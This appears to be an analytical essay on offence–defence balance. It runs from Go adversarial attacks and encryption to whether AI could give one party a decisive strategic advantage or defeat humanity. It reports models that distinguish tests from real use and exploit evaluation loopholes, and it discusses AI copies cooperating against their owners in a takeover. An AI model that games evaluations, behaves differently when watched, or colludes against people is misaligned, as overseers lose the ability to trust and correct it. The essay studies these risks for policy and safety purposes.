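
Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model covers both their ground invasion and their search for software flaws. It represents the attack surface as a set of separate points. Each side's investment gives it some coverage of each point, up to a maximum. A local contest success function determines the result at each point from the two sides' coverage, and another function combines the local results into an overall one.

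On a front, coverage is the force at each point, and the overall result is the total force that breaks through. In software, each point is a flaw, coverage is whether a side has found it, and the overall result is the number of flaws that only the attacker knows.

In this model, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker first and the defender later if four conditions hold:

- **Local defence superiority:** an attack on a fully covered point almost always fails.
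- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender fully covers every point.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where it has much better coverage than the defender.
- **Aggregative success:** the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

Together, these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A secret-key cipher, for example, has no front to fill, yet longer keys favour the defender from the start.

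Gap exploitation explains only why attackers gain at first. If the other three conditions hold and the defender has the resources for saturation, an attacker of any size fails. These conditions describe one way a defender can dominate and correspond to the question about coverage. Missile defence probably fails this test because the defender can't achieve saturation.

The model leaves out several other conditions on the list. It has a single round, so nobody adapts after a loss. A flaw that the defender's tools can't detect would prevent saturation however much the defender spends. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the result matters in practice only if defenders invest. An organisation that spends nothing on security stays at the stage where attackers gain.

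*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. Its model compares how much one more unit of AI investment achieves for an attacker and for a defender. The attacker can use AI to make stronger attacks or to undermine the AI that the defender has installed. For example, a company that relies on an AI filter for all its email gives attackers more reason to learn how to fool the filter. The defender's spending therefore makes the attacker's next unit of investment more effective, so a defender's early advantage can shrink.

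The two models disagree mainly about local defence superiority, the assumption that a fully covered point will withstand attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe make this assumption, which is reasonable for a flaw that a developer has fixed but less reasonable for a filter that an attacker can deceive.

### KataGo, Iraq and encryption

The list starts from the attacker's greater capability, but the adversary that beat KataGo was the weaker Go player by any ordinary measure. The list still covers this case if the fourth condition is met whenever there is a kind of attack the defender can't recognise, whichever side is more capable overall. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. KataGo lost because of a gap in what it had learned, despite its great strength elsewhere.

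KataGo could also adapt, so each side led only until the other trained again. After training on positions with rings, a version from May 2023 that searched 600 positions per move won all 400 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, which began building the ring at the side of the board instead of in the corner and won again.

Iraq fits only if the table lists each objective in its own row. To take Kuwait, the coalition had to defeat an army that stood and fought. To control Iraq after 2003, the Americans had to keep order almost everywhere, against opponents who could lose a fight, hide and try something else. The Americans still had better weapons and training, but five of the seven conditions had shifted at least partly in their opponents' favour.

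Arreguin-Toft (2001) found that the weaker side won nearly a third of 197 very unequal conflicts between 1800 and 1998. The stronger side usually won, but far less reliably than domination requires. Some strong countries also gave up wars they could have continued, because the outcome mattered less to them than to their opponents. None of the seven conditions covers this, since they concern what each side can do rather than what it is willing to sacrifice.

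Encryption is also awkward because a new algorithm can change an entry in the table overnight. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that increases how much each side invests from technology that changes what a given investment achieves. Faster computers increase investment, and a user can cancel their effect by adding a few bits to the key. A new algorithm changes what the same investment achieves, which can mean anything from slightly weakening the encryption to breaking it.

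A mild example is HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a Claude model found a better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. But it still takes exponential time, so doubling the key length would restore the lost security, though HAWK would lose much of its appeal, which was its efficiency. Shor's algorithm, by contrast, is fatal to RSA because no key of practical size would restore the defender's advantage.

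The "yes" entries for secret-key encryption are less certain than those for interactive proofs, because they depend on nobody having found a shortcut, while the entries for interactive proofs follow from a theorem. CIRG recommends designing systems so that users can replace a broken scheme quickly. That gives defenders time to adapt, but it doesn't protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

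### Which conditions are enough

A defender dominates if it can cover every point and full coverage stops an attack of any strength, as in the sum-check protocol. It also dominates if it can, with little effort, make an attack require more resources than the attacker has, as with long secret keys, or if it reaches a skill ceiling, as Schaeffer's checkers program did. Each of these is sufficient only if the attacker can't get around the defence, for example by stealing a key or exploiting a wrong specification.

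To win outright, an attacker needs an attack that almost always works and that the defender can't block without doing itself unacceptable harm. The attacker must also achieve its aim before the defender can adapt. A large quantum computer would meet all three conditions against recorded RSA traffic. The adversary trained against KataGo had a reliable attack, but KataGo could learn to counter it.

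The remaining conditions only change the odds. Needing to succeed just once helps an attacker, but a dishonest prover, who needs only one lucky number, still almost always fails. Having to succeed everywhere makes winning harder, though the chytrid fungus managed it in some species. A defender with the same tools as the attacker is more likely to keep up, but it may still use them too late.

Eight cases can't establish a general rule by themselves. Suppose a coin toss had decided each outcome. A rule that the attacker wins exactly when three particular conditions have particular answers would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight. But seven yes-or-no conditions allow 280 such rules, so on average about one would fit perfectly. Splitting the cases into thirteen rows doesn't solve this, because rows from the same case are not independent.

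The choice of cases is also biased, because lopsided victories and unbreakable ciphers attract more attention than contests that drag on. The three ways for a defender to dominate are more trustworthy than the rest of the list because they rest on mathematical arguments that don't depend on which cases were chosen. A fairer test of the conditions that only change the odds would be to pick new contests and answer the seven questions for each before looking up who won.

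## The dispute over whether defences can keep pace with AI

Some researchers think a highly capable AI system, or a person or state using one, could defeat everybody else at once. Others expect defenders to keep up, as they usually have with earlier technology. Nobody has seen such a contest, so both sides argue from premises about leads, numbers and institutions, some of which now look less plausible than they once did.

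### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for domination in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it control the world. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to the book, notes that the leaders of past technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom thought such a gap could be decisive if AI began to improve very fast, because a project that started slightly later might still be far behind when the leader finished.

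If a project's output doubles every T months, a lead of L months multiplies its output relative to its rival's by:

2^(L/T)

| Time for output to double | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | About 4,000 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | More than 10¹⁵ times |

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the same guide that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That takes just over 13 doublings, so a three-month lead would be enough only if output doubled about once a week.

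A commenter, Diego Caleiro, replied that the team might need to beat only the world's armies rather than match the whole economy, or that it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would probably seize a dominant company's assets before it could turn against them.

Christiano's budget is out of date, since the leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same total. With a three-month lead, its output would have to double every two weeks, which is still extremely fast.

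KatjaGrace adds that a very capable AI system might give nobody a decisive advantage if its developer sold copies to thousands of customers with different aims. The advantage requires one party to control enough of the copies, or the copies to act together.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* applies Bostrom's argument to states and claims that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes testing such claims by examining each route to that advantage separately. It considers what materials a route needs, how others could counter it, and how long someone would have control of the AI. An employee might have control for only a few hours, and the leaders of a coup for a few days. A route that requires new factories is therefore much easier to stop than one that requires only computers.

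### Many systems of human ability

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Once a company had trained a system that could do any job a person can do remotely, it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to buy more computers.

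Karnofsky's estimate assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, after an enormous training run. If it arrives sooner, after a smaller run, there will be fewer copies. For example, if training takes 10²⁷ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁵ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run only about 30,000 copies for a year, far fewer than the number of people who work at Google.

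The number of copies might not stay that low for long. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of running these copies fell as fast, the same spending would pay for about 66 million of them three years later. But benchmarks don't test whole jobs, so the cost of running the copies might fall more slowly.

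Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems cooperate against people. A balance of power between companies then wouldn't protect people, because each company's systems would be working against it. If most of the systems worked reliably for their owners instead, defenders would have a huge workforce too. Karnofsky makes a good case that domination doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but his argument depends on how many AI systems would turn against their owners.

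### Limits that only the defender obeys

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2022 that even a friendly AI as capable as the attacker could protect the world. Its developer would normally obey the law and avoid politically shocking actions, while an attacker would not. Protecting a power grid or a military network might require more access than cautious officials would give any AI. Stopping every dangerous project might mean intervening in countries without their consent.

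The first developer could give its safe design to everyone else, but Byrnes expected that somebody would eventually reject it. If each new developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of rejecting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent with 20 developers and 99 per cent with 100.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a friendly AI with a head start could gain overwhelming technology legally, for example by using resources in space, and could trade with other developers or persuade them. Another commenter pointed out that a country could monitor for pathogens and build defences on its own territory, so it might survive even if other countries did nothing. Byrnes thought a company careful enough to build a safe AI might be too careful to let it do what Shulman described.

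Legal limits can change quickly in an emergency. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, many governments closed most businesses within weeks. But they acted after people had started dying, so Byrnes's argument is strongest in the case of a sudden attack that leaves no time for new laws.

In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, added that a defender could hold out in most domains and still lose if victory in any one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, is enough for a takeover. An attacker that must get past four independent layers of defence, each of which stops it 80 per cent of the time, succeeds in only 0.16 per cent of attempts. But if it can attack in five separate domains and needs to win in just one, it succeeds about 5 per cent of the time even if each domain's defences are 99 per cent reliable.

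This argument is true almost by definition if any single domain is enough, but that is uncertain. An attacker who controlled a country's computers might still not control its people, just as the Americans took Baghdad without gaining control of Iraq's people. The Observatory itself said that it was unclear how strong an attacker would have to be in one domain, and it did not settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall.

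### The claim that the balance rarely changes

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the offence–defence balance has hardly changed through several technological revolutions. War deaths per capita varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

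Tabarrok tentatively attributed this stability to the fact that attackers also have to defend themselves. A hacker needs secure computers and an invader must hold the land it takes, so a technology that helps only attack or only defence matters less than it seems to.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as on the Western Front in the First World War, while an easy conquest may kill few people. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990. O'Keefe suggested measuring territory instead. Four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, a far larger share than any four groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

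O'Keefe also argued that a brief period of advantage might let an AI seize power permanently, even if the long-run average never changed. And an AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, since a pathogen that kills people doesn't harm computers. Tabarrok's explanation for stability between human armies may therefore not apply.

O'Keefe's last two points are persuasive, because a stable average is weak evidence about a single contest that the loser can't repeat. Tabarrok's evidence is better suited to predicting ordinary crime and war. Even for those, it mostly concerns states and whole economies, and one critic noted that the number of people a lone attacker can kill has risen sharply with modern weapons. His evidence on hacking also predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026.

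### Whether imbalances correct themselves

In a second essay, Tabarrok compared fears about the balance between attack and defence with predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. Those predictions ignored substitutes, which became worth using as oil prices rose. Similarly, when accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from a distance, bodyguards adopted armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier.

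This argument gives good reason to think that forecasts based on today's defences exaggerate future losses. But it holds only if an affordable defence exists and the defender can build it in time. Without those assumptions, it shows only that the defender will lose no more than what it is protecting, which could be a country's whole population.

A critic responded by citing generative adversarial networks, a method of producing realistic images. One neural network, the generator, makes fake pictures, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. Developers want them to stay evenly matched, but one can get so far ahead that the other stops learning.

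In the basic version of the method, the generator tries to minimise:

log(1 − D)

Here D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a fake picture being real. The correction the generator receives through the discriminator's score is proportional to D. If the discriminator is unsure, D is 0.5 and the correction is useful. If D is 0.001, the correction is 500 times weaker, so the generator learns most slowly when it is furthest behind. The newts that fell too far behind the garter snakes had a similar problem.

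A network that falls this far behind may still be able to recover, although the critic thought it could not. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues, who introduced the method in 2014, suggested having the generator maximise log D instead. The correction is then proportional to 1 − D, which is nearly 1 when the generator is losing badly. The example shows that a contest need not return to balance by itself, but that someone who can change the rules may be able to restore it. Human defenders can sometimes do this, for instance by redesigning a program instead of fixing its flaws one at a time.

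### Capability, power and defensive acceleration

Narayanan and Kapoor, who questioned the chess analogy in *AI as Normal Technology*, also distinguished capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable AI with no money, equipment or permissions has little power. They argued that people can limit what AI systems are allowed to do even if nobody can limit how capable they become, and that businesses adopt new technology slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

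That distinction is useful, but owners have strong commercial reasons to give capable systems more power, and criminals will do so without waiting for permission. Slow adoption also has a drawback, because an organisation that takes years to adopt AI for its work may take just as long to adopt it for defence.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration and formally verified software, rather than all technologies equally. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2002. Defensive acceleration does not require knowing who will attack, and several of these defences work whatever tools the attacker has.

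Buterin accepted that time remained a problem. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Later that year he criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI takes over the world, for giving the attacker rapidly improving technology while defenders barely improved. One reply agreed that better defences might prevent a sudden defeat, but said that a country such as France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

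### How large a lead one developer could gain

The leading companies' public models have stayed close in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best. That is roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate of about 14 points a year. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Unreleased models could be further apart.

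A developer could pull away from its rivals if AI sped up its research more than theirs. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined such acceleration with access to internal data. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

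The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. After a year, a developer that started three months ahead would lead by about four months if it progressed at 1.1 times its rivals' pace, 15 months at twice their pace and 26 months at 2.9 times. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so Anthropic's lead may not be growing if its rivals are accelerating too.

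Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That description is broader than the finding, which may not extend to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

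Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

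Both companies' reports could be accurate, since they cover different organisations and use different measures. Writing code faster helps less if researchers spend much of their time on other work. Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled this limit, though some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. If coding is half the work, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job only about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace. AI that also chose and interpreted experiments would weaken this limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

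### How long defenders have better models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so companies can reserve a capability for defenders only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind the best public models.

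If a task costs $1 million with AI today and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. This supports Byrnes's expectation that many groups will eventually have access to dangerous capabilities, even if only one company has them at first.

Defenders will have better models a few months before attackers do, but this lead helps only if they use the models. It helps Mozilla much more than a small hospital that is slow to update its software. It would help little against a pathogen unless the defences were already in place.

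### Whether defenders can trust defensive AI

A defender that gives an AI control of its networks also depends on that AI's loyalty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Running more copies of the same model would not solve this, because they would share the same hidden flaws.

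Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more reassuring about slightly older models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

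Defenders can use an untrusted AI safely where they can easily check its work. A proof assistant can reject a false proof no matter who wrote it, and engineers can test a proposed fix before installing it. An AI that must react to an attack within seconds is much harder to supervise. Defensive AI is therefore likely to help first with preparation, such as finding flaws and verifying software, and only later with stopping attacks in progress.

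### Giving defenders early access

Developers can let defenders use a new model before everyone else. Mozilla's work with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shows what this can achieve. OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders.

A three-month head start would let defenders repair a lot. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, about one in eight is still exposed after 90 days. But those 90 days start when the fix becomes available, so any time defenders spend finding the flaw and writing the fix leaves more machines exposed when attackers catch up.

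Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that restricting access to a model reduces misuse but also limits the spread of defensive uses. A short list of approved users is easy to police, but will probably favour large companies over the small organisations that most need help. Adding more users makes leaks and resold access more likely. Early access is still one of the cheapest measures, and it works best when a few well-run organisations can protect many others.

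### Pacing development

Slowing the most advanced developers would give defenders more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws requiring outside testing and allowing governments to block risky training. Under his plan, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

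Another objection to waiting is that if the leading companies wait three months and a rival three months behind does not, the rival catches up. A wait that binds every serious competitor would preserve the lead, but it requires agreement between countries that distrust one another. Waiting alone could still be worthwhile for a country if its own leading model is the greatest danger, since catching a serious fault may matter more than staying ahead.

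Any limit on capability also needs a measure, and on 30 November OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward that can add abilities without improving perplexity.

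### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would not let a rival gain control of the world through AI, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would threaten to sabotage its project, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

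Sabotaging a rival's AI project is less like nuclear deterrence than the name suggests, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but must sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. The country therefore has to know how far its rival has got. If the rival's capability doubles every month, it grows eightfold during a three-month delay in noticing. Better algorithms are hard to detect, even when they run in large data centres that are easy to see.

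A state that acts on weak evidence may attack a harmless project. If ten projects a year each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 40 per cent. The target might retaliate, and it could hide or harden its data centres in response to the threat. Agreed limits and shared monitoring of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, would reduce the risk of mistakes. But rivals that could agree on such monitoring might also be able to agree on pacing.

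Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before general AI or from the race itself, and whether general AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. Sabotage is most promising if the danger comes from one state's huge, visible project, but it would do almost nothing about a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
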